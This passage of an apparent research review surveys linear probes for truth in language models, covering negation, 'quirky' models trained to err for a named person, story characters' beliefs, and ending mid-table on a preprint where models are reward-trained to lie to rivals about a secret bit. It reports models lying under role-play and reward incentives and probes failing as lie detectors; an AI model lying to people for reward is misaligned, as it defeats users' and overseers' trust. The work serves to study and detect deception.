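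Five of the six scores in the "Negated" column are below chance. On the facts, a probe that tracked the truth of the whole statement should have stayed near 0.82, and one that tracked the bare proposition should have fallen to about 0.18. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and contains no negation" as another property that a probe might pick up. Such a probe would call every negated statement false and score about 0.5, since roughly half of them are true. The actual scores of 0.37 to 0.41 look like a mixture of whole-statement truth and bare-proposition truth, with somewhat more weight on the bare proposition. But accuracy also depends on the threshold, and without AUROCs we can't be sure how much of the drop came from the threshold.

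Adding negations to the training data helped less than one might expect. The probes tested on negated facts had trained on 550 negated company statements and about 16,000 statements from the original datasets. If we treat the original statements as affirmative, the four-average model predicts little improvement from such a small share of negations. For a difference-in-means probe to rank negated statements correctly, the vector for the whole statement's truth would have to be at least 97% as long as the vector for the bare proposition's truth, down from 100% without the negations. The training data also contained the affirmative form of every negated test fact, with the opposite label. These probes had three hidden layers, so the linear calculation is only a rough guide. Still, the poor recovery doesn't show that the model lacked a representation of the whole statement's truth.

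Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed for finding truth without labels. CCS takes a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose two outputs are far apart and sum to 1. A probe that tracks truth meets these conditions, but so does one that detects negation, because exactly one statement in each pair contains a "not". At the last layer, the probes gave affirmative statements an average output of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each group was true. Overall accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Burns and colleagues had anticipated this problem and normalised the two groups of activations separately to keep probes from detecting the negation, but in these experiments the probes still detected it.

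### City statements and their negations

Marks and Tegmark used linear probes and much more uniform sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France". They first plotted the activations along their principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false affirmative statements about cities separated along one axis, and true and false negated statements separated along a roughly perpendicular axis. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in earlier layers and in the same direction in later layers.

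Model size had a similar effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" separated in the opposite direction from their counterparts with "smaller". In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separated in the same direction.

To explain these patterns, Marks and Tegmark proposed two features. The first correlates with truth in both datasets, and the second correlates with truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other. The axes are opposite when only the second feature is prominent, roughly perpendicular when both are, and aligned when only the first is.

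The second feature could be something other than truth, such as "close association" between a city and a country, or the probability of the text. LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the statement false. The log probability of a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for affirmative city statements and at −0.63 for negated ones. The truth of the bare proposition, association and probability nearly coincide for city statements, so a probing experiment on this dataset alone can't distinguish them.

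If this explanation is right, training on both datasets should cancel the second feature. Probes trained on city statements and their negations did have higher average accuracy on other datasets than probes trained on the affirmative statements alone. Most of this gain came from negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, so the probes might only have learned to handle the word "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped on the other datasets, even though neither kind contains "not", which suggests that the reversal itself matters.

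Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses these directions. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far this moved the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" towards the preference it has when given true statements. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means the full distance. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction from affirmative city statements scored 0.77, and the direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85. Logistic regression directions from the same two training sets scored 0.13 and 0.33. None of the altered statements contained a negation, so including negations in the training set gave a more effective direction even where the two truths coincide.

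This did not hold for the number comparisons. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" statements lowered the score of the difference-in-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26, although it made the probe more accurate on the same Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it. A balanced training set therefore seems to improve a probe's transfer fairly reliably, but it less reliably yields a direction that influences the model's answers.

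### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

It remained unclear whether models have one truth direction for both affirmative and negated statements or a separate one for each. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) addressed this question with an explicit model of the activations. They collected affirmative statements on six topics (city locations, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries and assorted scientific facts) and negated each statement. Their main experiments use activations at the final token in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

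For any statement, let $\tau$ be +1 if the whole statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let $p$ be +1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The model approximates the activation by

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}+\tau\,(\mathbf{t}_G+p\,\mathbf{t}_P).$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation of the statement's dataset. The general truth direction, $\mathbf{t}_G$, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, $\mathbf{t}_P$, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative, but lower if they contain a negation. The product $\tau p$ is the truth of the bare proposition, so this is the four-average model with $\mathbf{t}_G$ in place of $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{t}_P$ in place of $\mathbf{b}$. The polarity vector, $\mathbf{d}$, is included in $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ because each dataset has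 only one polarity.

To estimate the two directions, Bürger and colleagues subtract each dataset's average and choose the vectors that minimise the total squared distance between the real activations and the approximation. This is ordinary least squares, and with balanced data the solution is simple. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_A$ be the average true activation minus the average false one among affirmative statements, and let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_N$ be the same difference among negated statements. Then

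$$\mathbf{t}_G=\tfrac14(\boldsymbol{\delta}_A+\boldsymbol{\delta}_N),\qquad \mathbf{t}_P=\tfrac14(\boldsymbol{\delta}_A-\boldsymbol{\delta}_N).$$

It follows that $\boldsymbol{\delta}_A=2(\mathbf{t}_G+\mathbf{t}_P)$, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two vectors, as does any probe trained on the agreement cells. On negated statements, the contribution of $\mathbf{t}_P$ changes sign and opposes that of $\mathbf{t}_G$. The earlier probes failed because they had found the general direction mixed with $\mathbf{t}_P$, so their failures are consistent with the idea that the model represents truth.

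Bürger and colleagues estimated the directions $\mathbf{t}_G$ and $\mathbf{t}_P$ from five topics and tested them on the sixth. AUROCs along $\mathbf{t}_G$ were close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while those along $\mathbf{t}_P$ were close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The direction estimated from affirmative statements alone did not accurately separate true negated statements from false ones.

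They also asked how many directions truth occupies. In each dataset, they averaged the centred activations of true and false statements separately, then computed the principal components of the averages. With affirmative datasets only, the first component explained about 60% of the variance, far more than any other. With affirmative and negated datasets together, two components were much larger than the rest and jointly explained more than 60%. The first had a cosine of 0.98 with $\mathbf{t}_G$ and the second a cosine of 0.97 with $\mathbf{t}_P$. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or statements translated into German, produced no large third component. Results were similar for the other models in the study, including versions of Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2.

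Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that two directions is only a lower bound. After they removed both from the activations, a new probe could still separate true city statements from false ones, though it no longer worked on other topics. When they added conjunctions to the probe's training data, it also worked on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics, so these sentences seem to have some truth-related structure of their own.

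The model appears to represent some statements without polarity. True and false number comparisons with "larger" and "smaller" separated along $\mathbf{t}_G$ but not along $\mathbf{t}_P$. For this reason, Bürger and colleagues prefer to describe the plane by a general and a polarity-sensitive direction rather than by an affirmative and a negated one. A classifier that first sorted every statement into affirmative or negated would have no obvious category for these comparisons.

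### The TTPD classifier

Even a good direction needs a threshold, and affirmative and negated statements need slightly different ones. If the vector for polarity isn't exactly perpendicular to $\mathbf{t}_G$, inserting "not" shifts a statement's score along $\mathbf{t}_G$ whatever its truth. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built, Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD), corrects for the shift in four steps:

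1. Estimate $\mathbf{t}_G$ by least squares from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Train a logistic regression to distinguish affirmative from negated statements, which gives a polarity direction $\mathbf{p}$.
3. Project each activation onto $\mathbf{t}_G$ and $\mathbf{p}$, which reduces it to two numbers.
4. Train a second logistic regression to predict truth from these two numbers.

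The polarity direction $\mathbf{p}$ indicates whether a statement contains a negation, not whether anything is true. It corresponds to the agreement vector $\mathbf{d}$ and is different from the polarity-sensitive direction $\mathbf{t}_P$. TTPD needs negated statements in training to separate $\mathbf{t}_P$ from $\mathbf{t}_G$, but does not use $\mathbf{t}_P$ afterward. TTPD is still a linear probe because a weighted sum of two projections is itself a projection.

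Bürger and colleagues compared it with logistic regression on the full activations, a mass-mean probe with a learned threshold, and CCS. They trained all four on affirmative and negated statements. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over repeated training runs.

| Classifier | Unseen topics | Role-played lies and honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
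| Mass-mean | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

Every classifier was trained on both polarities, so neither column is a held-out-cell test for negation. On unseen topics, logistic regression does as well as TTPD. The most informative comparison is with the mass-mean probe, whose direction is the same as $\mathbf{t}_G$ when the data are balanced. Its small deficit of 1.7 and 3.3 points is therefore roughly the gain from the polarity correction. Most of the benefit comes from training on both polarities and averaging over them.

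The role-play results come from 26 scenarios, each with a version that gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct a reason to lie and a version that didn't. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who has to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. Of 208 replies, Bürger judged 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest, and the table covers only these. The house doesn't exist, so a lie about its termites is false according to the prompt but has no world truth value. The high score is therefore evidence that $\mathbf{t}_G$ responds to what the context makes true, at least where world knowledge doesn't contradict it.

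Logistic regression did much worse here, mainly because of its direction. The AUROC for separating lies from honest replies was about 1.00 along $\mathbf{t}_G$ but only about 0.86 along the direction from logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues suspect that logistic regression does worse because it learns the direction and threshold at the same time. It may also rely more on features that predict truth only within the training topics, like the one that remained in the city statements.

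TTPD's own errors come more often from the threshold. For example, it misclassified roughly 200 city statements, all of them false, even though $\mathbf{t}_G$ ranked every true city statement above every false one. Most of its few errors in the role-play scenarios were also lies that it classified as honest.

The 94% score on lies calls for some caution. On 18 ambiguous lies, such as an agent admitting to a minor termite problem a year ago, TTPD's accuracy was only 59%. A classifier could also score well by detecting the incentive to lie, since the model mostly lied when it had one. TTPD correctly classified 82% of the honest replies the model gave despite an incentive to lie, which is evidence against this explanation, but there were only six such replies. Later, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the eight earlier lie-detection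 probes it tested fail when the model plays a persona with false beliefs.

### From early layers to later ones

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their scatter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeats the analysis at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of their model. At each layer, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities is tested on negated ones.

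From layer 4 onwards, this probe was almost perfect on new affirmative statements. Its training data contained no negated statements at any layer. On negated statements, its AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked them almost entirely backwards, but by the middle layers it ranked them well. Testing only affirmative statements would have shown no difference between layer 7 and layer 16.

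The paper also measures how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, $\mathbf{t}_P$ explained about 0.38 and $\mathbf{t}_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12 both explained about 0.33, and in the middle layers $\mathbf{t}_G$ explained the larger share as the share of $\mathbf{t}_P$ declined. If we treat these shares as squared lengths of perpendicular vectors, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions is about −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. The negative cosine agrees with the reversed rankings in the early layers. The cosine of 0 explains why an affirmative probe failed on negated statements in the study by Bürger and colleagues, who happened to choose layer 12.

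*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* concludes that the two-dimensional picture reflects "a stage of transition" rather than a universal property. The plots by Marks and Tegmark support this, since the axes in LLaMA-2-13B also went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. This order makes sense because a network that computes the truth of a negated statement from its polarity and the bare proposition has to represent whether Paris is in France, or at least whether the two are associated, before it can compute whether "Paris is not in France" is true.

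The paper's further claim that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity is misleading. A probe that captured only polarity would have an AUROC of 0.5 within the negated statements, because they all have the same polarity. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe tracks the bare proposition or something correlated with it.

The decline of $\mathbf{t}_P$ is measured as a share of the variance, which can fall because the vector shrinks or because other vectors grow. Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so the truth of the bare proposition may still be readable in layers well after it has stopped interfering with the probe. Only the ratio of the vectors' lengths matters for transfer, but a probe trained on both polarities to predict the truth of the bare proposition would better test whether the model still represents it.

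Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, however, failed on negation in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b, long after the transition should have ended. This could be because they used an older model, nonlinear probes or more varied statements, or because they read the activation at the last word rather than at the full stop. In a sentence about Paris and France, the activation at "France" might retain the association between the two into later layers than the activation at the full stop. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the claim that $\mathbf{t}_P$ stops mattering after the middle layers is best supported for simple statements probed at the final full stop.

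### Three directions, and a smaller model

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, studied the same four cells without fitting a probe to truth labels. They used four versions of a statement about each city, with the correct or an incorrect country and with or without "not", and took activations from layer 16 of the 32-layer Llama-2-7b. The four versions give six kinds of pair. Their method takes the difference between the activations in each pair and finds the directions along which these differences vary most compared with the activations themselves. These directions are the eigenvectors of a matrix, and swapping the two members of a pair doesn't change them, so the method doesn't require labels showing which member is true.

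The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by the truth of the bare proposition, and the third by polarity. This is consistent with the two directions Bürger and colleagues found, because they had removed polarity when they subtracted each dataset's average. Neither the number of directions nor the right angles between them are informative, because the differences between four averages span at most three dimensions and the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be perpendicular.

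Each eigenvector matched one of the three labels. If the underlying vectors had been far from perpendicular, the eigenvectors would generally have been blends of them, so the four-average model's assumption of right angles seems reasonable for this dataset and layer. Under that assumption, the eigenvectors are also ordered by the lengths of the underlying vectors, which would make the general truth vector the longest. By the middle of this model, then, the general direction seems to have become stronger than the polarity-sensitive one, which was still clearly present.

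*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, repeated the two-by-two design in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model with 28 layers. At layer 14, a direction estimated from affirmative statements scored an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements about new facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, estimated from both polarities, scored 0.954 on the negated statements. So the small model did represent the truth of negated statements linearly, but training on affirmative statements alone did not find that representation.

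The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, so $\mathbf{t}_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $\mathbf{t}_G$ if the two are perpendicular. Vicidomini also computed the main direction of the differences between true and false statements in a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, without using the polarity labels. At layer 15 this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $\mathbf{t}_P$ and only 0.157 with $\mathbf{t}_G$. Vicidomini presents this calculation as a way to recover $\mathbf{t}_P$, but in a layer where $\mathbf{t}_G$ was longer, it would return $\mathbf{t}_G$ first. The recovery and the negative cosine therefore largely reflect the same fact, that $\mathbf{t}_P$ is longer than $\mathbf{t}_G$.

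Halfway through the network, the small Qwen model was still in the state that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct left after about a third of its layers. Scale may explain this, since Marks and Tegmark saw a similar difference between small and large LLaMA models, but the Qwen and Llama models also differ in training data and architecture. Vicidomini chose layer 14 for its performance on affirmative statements, which doesn't show whether the transition has happened, and did not report polarity results layer by layer. $\mathbf{t}_G$ might become dominant in later layers of the same model, or the transition might never finish in a model of this size.

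For negation, the evidence favours a stage of processing over a fixed two-dimensional format, but the stage's position varies between models, and some models may not complete it. Whether a probe needs negated statements in its training data therefore depends on the layer. The usual method of choosing the layer with the clearest separation does not avoid the problem, because in Llama-3-8B training on affirmative statements alone failed at that layer. Training on both polarities avoids the problem in every layer where $\mathbf{t}_G$ is strong enough to read, but requires knowing in advance that negation is the context to balance.

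## Truth according to a named person: quirky models and story characters

The word "not" reverses the truth of every statement that contains it, whereas a mistaken person may be right about one city and wrong about the next. Researchers have created this kind of disagreement between a person's beliefs and the facts by training a model to give a named person's wrong answers, and by giving a model stories in which a character misses an event.

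### Models that err when the prompt names Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make systematic errors when it names Bob. They wanted to know whether a probe could find the correct answer in the activations while the model was giving a wrong one. They wrote 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each dataset separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. Six of the eight were Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion parameters), and the others were Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

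In each dataset, Bob's answers follow a simple rule. For example, he thinks a city is in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

| City | In the Northern hemisphere? | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | yes | yes |
| New York | yes | no |
| Sydney | no | yes |
| Buenos Aires | no | no |

Context truth here is the answer of the person named in the prompt. It always matches world truth in Alice's prompts, but in Bob's prompts the two differ for New York and Sydney, so these cities fill the disagreement cells.

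A probe trained on Alice's prompts could therefore track either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. It can't have learned Bob's rule, because Alice's prompts also cover New York and Sydney, where that rule gives the wrong label. On the disagreement cells, the probe's AUROC is 1 if it tracks the correct answer and 0 if it tracks the output. Mallen and colleagues call these two outcomes context-independent and context-dependent generalisation.

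They also split the questions by difficulty and compared the easiest quarter with the hardest. For arithmetic, difficulty is the size of the smaller number. For geography, cities with fewer people count as harder. Crossing difficulty with the name gives these transfer tests:

| Training prompts | Test prompts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob | the name |
| Bob, with Bob's answers as labels | Alice | the name |
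| Alice, easy | Alice, hard | the difficulty |
| Alice, easy | Bob, hard | both |

Pairing Alice's easy questions with Bob's hard ones imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions, and the model may be untruthful on hard ones.

### The gap recovered

Raw AUROCs on Bob's prompts are hard to compare across datasets because Bob's rules differ in how often they give the right answer. In the capitals dataset, Bob thinks a region's capital is its largest city, which is often correct. In the arithmetic datasets, he adds one to the first digit of the true result, so he thinks that 23 + 45 = 78. No result in these datasets can satisfy both Alice and Bob, so a probe for Bob's answers will tend to rank correct results below wrong ones.

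Mallen and colleagues therefore measure the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from the last layer in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of one trained to predict the correct answers from the last layer in Alice's. Both probes are scored against the correct answers. On Bob's hard questions, the average floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe's AUROC 0.79. The best probe recovered $(0.79-0.53)/(0.87-0.53)$, or about 76% of the gap. Mallen and colleagues report 75%, and the difference could be due to rounding.

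Without the difficulty split, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between a floor AUROC of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.89, reaching about 0.85. For the harder questions, both the name and the difficulty change, so the 75% can't be attributed to difficulty alone.

The measure becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. For the hard capitals questions, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.93, so the best method scored −103% even though its AUROC was only about 0.04 below the floor. To keep such cases from dominating, Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs before calculating the ratio.

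They compared seven kinds of linear probe. Four use contrast pairs, meaning that the experimenter appends each possible answer to the question in turn and records the activations at the answer. The table gives the average share of the gap recovered.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
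| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| CRC | 66% | 54% |

Linear discriminant analysis adjusts the difference in means to account for the data varying more in some directions than in others. CRC, like CCS, needs almost no labels. It finds the direction along which the differences between members of contrast pairs vary most, and uses labelled examples only to decide which end of that direction means "true".

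CCS and CRC scored lowest, but they rarely switched to the model's output. Unlike the supervised probes' scores, their scores on Alice's easy questions also predicted their scores on Bob's hard ones well. CCS did better here than in Levinstein and Herrmann's negation experiments, possibly because Mallen and colleagues first removed all linear information about which answer the prompt ended with.

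When CCS and CRC trained on every context, including Bob's hard questions, their recovery fell to 15% and 36%, respectively, although methods that need few labels should have benefited from the extra data. Bob's answers are as consistent under negation as the correct ones, so nothing in either method strongly favors the truth once his prompts are in the training data.

The wording of the questions also mattered. With varied templates instead of a single one, the average recovery across methods in Mistral 7B fell from 63% to 41%, and CCS dropped from 67% to about zero. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

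### Middle layers and late layers

In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts usually tracked the correct answer on Bob's prompts. Results were less predictable in later layers, where some probes tracked the model's output instead.

The correct answer can still be read from the late layers. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the correct answers in Bob's own prompts, it reached an AUROC of about 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. Transfer from Alice to Bob fails there because of the probe's direction. In the four-average model, it fails when the context-truth vector is longer than the world-truth vector. We expect the context-truth vector to grow near the end of the network, where the model prepares its next token, because in Bob's prompts that token is Bob's answer.

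Transfer is good in the middle layers plausibly because the pretrained model already computes the correct answer and fine-tuning only replaces it near the output. The main experiments used LoRA, which adds a small correction to each weight matrix instead of retraining the whole matrix. With full fine-tuning, the best method's recovery on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69% (both figures exclude the largest Pythia model). This result fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because nobody traced the computation itself.

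In the negation experiments, too, the context took effect only after the early layers. The best layers to probe depend on the target. A probe for the truth of a negated sentence needs layers after that point, while a probe for Alice's answer in Bob's prompts needs layers before it.

Mallen and colleagues choose a layer without looking at Bob's prompts. They take the earliest layer whose AUROC on the training distribution is at least 95% as far above chance (0.5) as the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, they use the first layer to reach 0.88. They accept slightly lower accuracy on Alice's prompts to avoid the late layers.

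Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts also tended to keep predicting his answers in Alice's prompts, although the model's output there was correct. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that predicted the opposite of the output would give the same results. But where Alice and Bob agree, logistic regression probes trained on one person's prompts gave the same answer as those trained on the other's 75% of the time, which is evidence against a simple reversal. The models therefore seem to represent both people's answers, whichever person the prompt names. This is less surprising for something like Bob's hemisphere rule, since a model may represent a city's longitude anyway.

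The same probes can also flag untruthful contexts. Mallen and colleagues collected the probe scores from all layers, fitted a Gaussian to the scores from Alice's easy questions and measured each new example's distance from it. The best version of this detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95. It was nearly perfect on most datasets but weaker where the model had barely learned Bob's errors, so it probably isn't just detecting the name.

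### What a story character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, put the error into the text instead. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in another. A statement about the pitcher follows the story.

| Noor and the swap | Statement | True in the story | True according to Noor |
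|---|---|---|---|
| sees it | the pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| sees it | the pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| does not see it | the pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| does not see it | the pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

The pitcher is fictional, so the facts of the story take the place of world truth. Noor's belief takes the place of context truth. The flag that reverses the answers is whether she sees the swap.

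Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which move information between tokens, using activations at the end of the statement. Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and the best head averaged 97.8% accuracy over 100 random splits. Probes on most heads were at chance when predicting whether the character believed the statement, but a small group in the middle layers did better, with the best averaging 78.3%.

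That 78.3% can't come from the story's facts alone. A head that tracked only the facts would get the character's belief right whenever she saw the event and never when she missed it. The best head scored 80.7% on stories where the character knew the truth and 76.2% on stories where she didn't.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a single probe to sort statements into all four combinations, and its best average accuracy was 79.0%, where chance is 25%. They take this as evidence that individual heads represent both parties' beliefs together, but the probe could succeed without a direction for the character's belief. Suppose a head encodes only the story's facts and whether Noor saw the swap, on perpendicular axes. The four combinations then sit at the corners of a square, and a four-way linear classifier can identify each corner. A two-way linear probe can't read Noor's belief from the same square,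 because her belief is the product of the two labels. The two-way score of 78.3% is therefore better evidence that heads represent the character's belief linearly.

Zhu and colleagues trained every probe on both kinds of story, which is mixed fitting, so neither score comes from a held-out-cell test. That test would require training only on stories in which the character sees the event and scoring the probes on the others. The 97.8% for the story's facts may also have a simpler explanation. In stories built like Noor's, the true statement is always the one that describes the situation after the event, so a head could do well by matching the statement to the latest change.

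### Steering the model towards another point of view

Zhu and colleagues tested whether these directions affect the model's answers by adding them to the outputs of selected heads while the model answered questions about what the characters believed. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Both" is the share of scenarios that the model answered correctly in both versions.

| Direction added | Mistral: character knows | Mistral: character doesn't | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: character knows | DeepSeek: character doesn't | DeepSeek: both |
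|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| True for the character | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| False in the story | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| True for the character, false in the story | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

In Mistral, the direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect, but the four-way probe's direction for "true for the character, false in the story" raised the share of scenarios with both answers correct from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the latter direction greatly improved the answers about mistaken characters but worsened those about informed characters, so the share with both correct was no higher than with a random direction.

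This pattern could arise if the direction makes the model treat the character as unaware. That would correct answers about characters who missed the event and make some answers about characters who saw it wrong. In the four-average model, the average activation for "true for the character, false in the story" contains a disagreement part, which in these stories means the character missed the event. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of Mistral's decline on informed characters to answers in an invalid format.

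They then used the same direction to steer the models on other tasks. On questions about what a character would do next, steering raised the share of scenarios with both answers correct from 26% to 33% in Mistral and from 31% to 37% in DeepSeek. On questions that require working backwards from an action to a belief, the share rose from 16% to 22% in Mistral and was essentially unchanged in DeepSeek. On ToMi, a benchmark with differently written stories, Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. These results, which measure the effects of steering rather than probe scores, suggest that the direction isn't specific to one question format. They don't show that a probe for a character's belief would work on a combination of belief and fact that was absent from its training.

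### Errors in the weights and errors in the text

A quirky model's prompt contains only Bob's name, and his errors are stored in the weights, whereas the model has to infer Noor's error from what the text says she saw. Asking an ordinary model to play a persona falls somewhere in between. The experiments with Alice and Bob are much more informative for the held-out-cell test, because the probes were trained without Bob's prompts and still tracked the correct answer on them. The experiments with story characters show that a probe can read two truths from one set of activations when its training data contain all four combinations.

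The training that makes quirky models convenient also limits what they show, because it taught each model only Alice's correct answers and one other set of answers, which puts little pressure on the model to overwrite the truth. Mallen and colleagues doubt that a language model keeps every person's views available in every context. Their probes were also trained on prompts in which the model was truthful. If a model never used the truth to answer, and answered checkable questions correctly for some other reason, the probe's training data would not contain a truthful mechanism for it to find.

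Later work has repeated parts of both experiments. *MechELK* (2026), the least direct repetition, lists quirky versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 among its test cases, but its description of the data as 1,200 factual questions doesn't match the original 12 datasets. It also scores methods by how often they recover the right answer rather than by the gap recovered, so its results are hard to compare with the transfer from Alice to Bob.

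Later studies have examined characters' beliefs more closely. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed models of different sizes and training histories, using control tasks to check that the probes weren't succeeding merely because the activations had many dimensions. Larger and fine-tuned models represented beliefs better, but even neutral changes to the prompt could impair the representations. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this sensitivity affects how models represent other people's beliefs, while their representation of the story's facts is fairly stable. This is consistent with the large difference between the two kinds of representation in Mistral. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the probing of attention heads to models that process video, and finds combinations of beliefs that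 are linearly separable in LLaVA-Next-Video.

A probe for one character's belief may also pick up another's. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked models about a character who always knows where an object is. Olmo2 13b's answers still depended on whether a different character knew the location. This evidence is behavioural, but if the activations mix the two characters in the same way, a probe will mix them too.

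Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for the point in the computation where belief and reality separate. They gave Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2 models prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by an unfinished sentence about what Anna thinks or about the actual cup. They then searched for a small set of directions whose contents, when copied from one prompt into a second, change the model's answer on the second prompt to the colour from the first.

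They found that belief and reality share the directions that hold the colour. Directions fitted only to questions about Anna's belief were 87% to 95% as effective on questions about the real cup. A different set of directions, at the last word of the question, determined which colour the model gave. In every test case, copying the belief version of these directions made the model give the colour that matched Anna's belief, and copying the reality version made it give the true colour. The two versions were nearly perpendicular, and using one in place of the other had at most 16% of the effect in the main comparison.

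These experiments have the model name a colour and don't use a truth probe, but they affect how to interpret one. Steele and colleagues found that an ordinary linear probe at the colour word identified perfectly whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality, but changing the shared directions that control the answer there had the same effect on both kinds of question. The prompts come from a small set of templates, and the interventions cover only models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. Still, a probe that separates a character's belief from the facts at one token may not be detecting the signal that the model uses to choose between them.

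## A secret bit reported to an ally and to a rival

Quirky models learned Bob's errors from examples of his wrong answers. The main models in Jayabahu's September 2026 preprint learned to lie without such examples, because lying to one kind of listener earned a reward. This makes them closer to the case that worries people who want to use truth probes as lie detectors.

### The game and its four labels

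The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit, and the model answers with a single token. The reward is +1 for telling an ally the truth, −1 for lying to an ally, +1.5 for lying to a rival, and −2 for telling a rival the truth. If half the users are rivals, a model that always tells the truth averages −0.5, one that always lies averages 0.25, and one that lies only to rivals averages 1.25. The best policy must therefore use both the bit and the user's role.

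Jayabahu made models lie in two ways. The reward-trained models had a LoRA adapter trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes rewarded answers more likely. The instructed models had the original weights and a system prompt line instructing them to lie to rivals. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

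In the plain game, the answer "1" is also the character "1", so a probe could succeed by detecting which character the model is about to print. A second version removes this shortcut with a letter code. Each trial draws two new letters and decides at random which of them stands for 0. Suppose K stands for 0, T stands for 1 and the secret bit is 1. The trial then has these four labels:

| Label | What it records | If an ally asks | If a rival asks |
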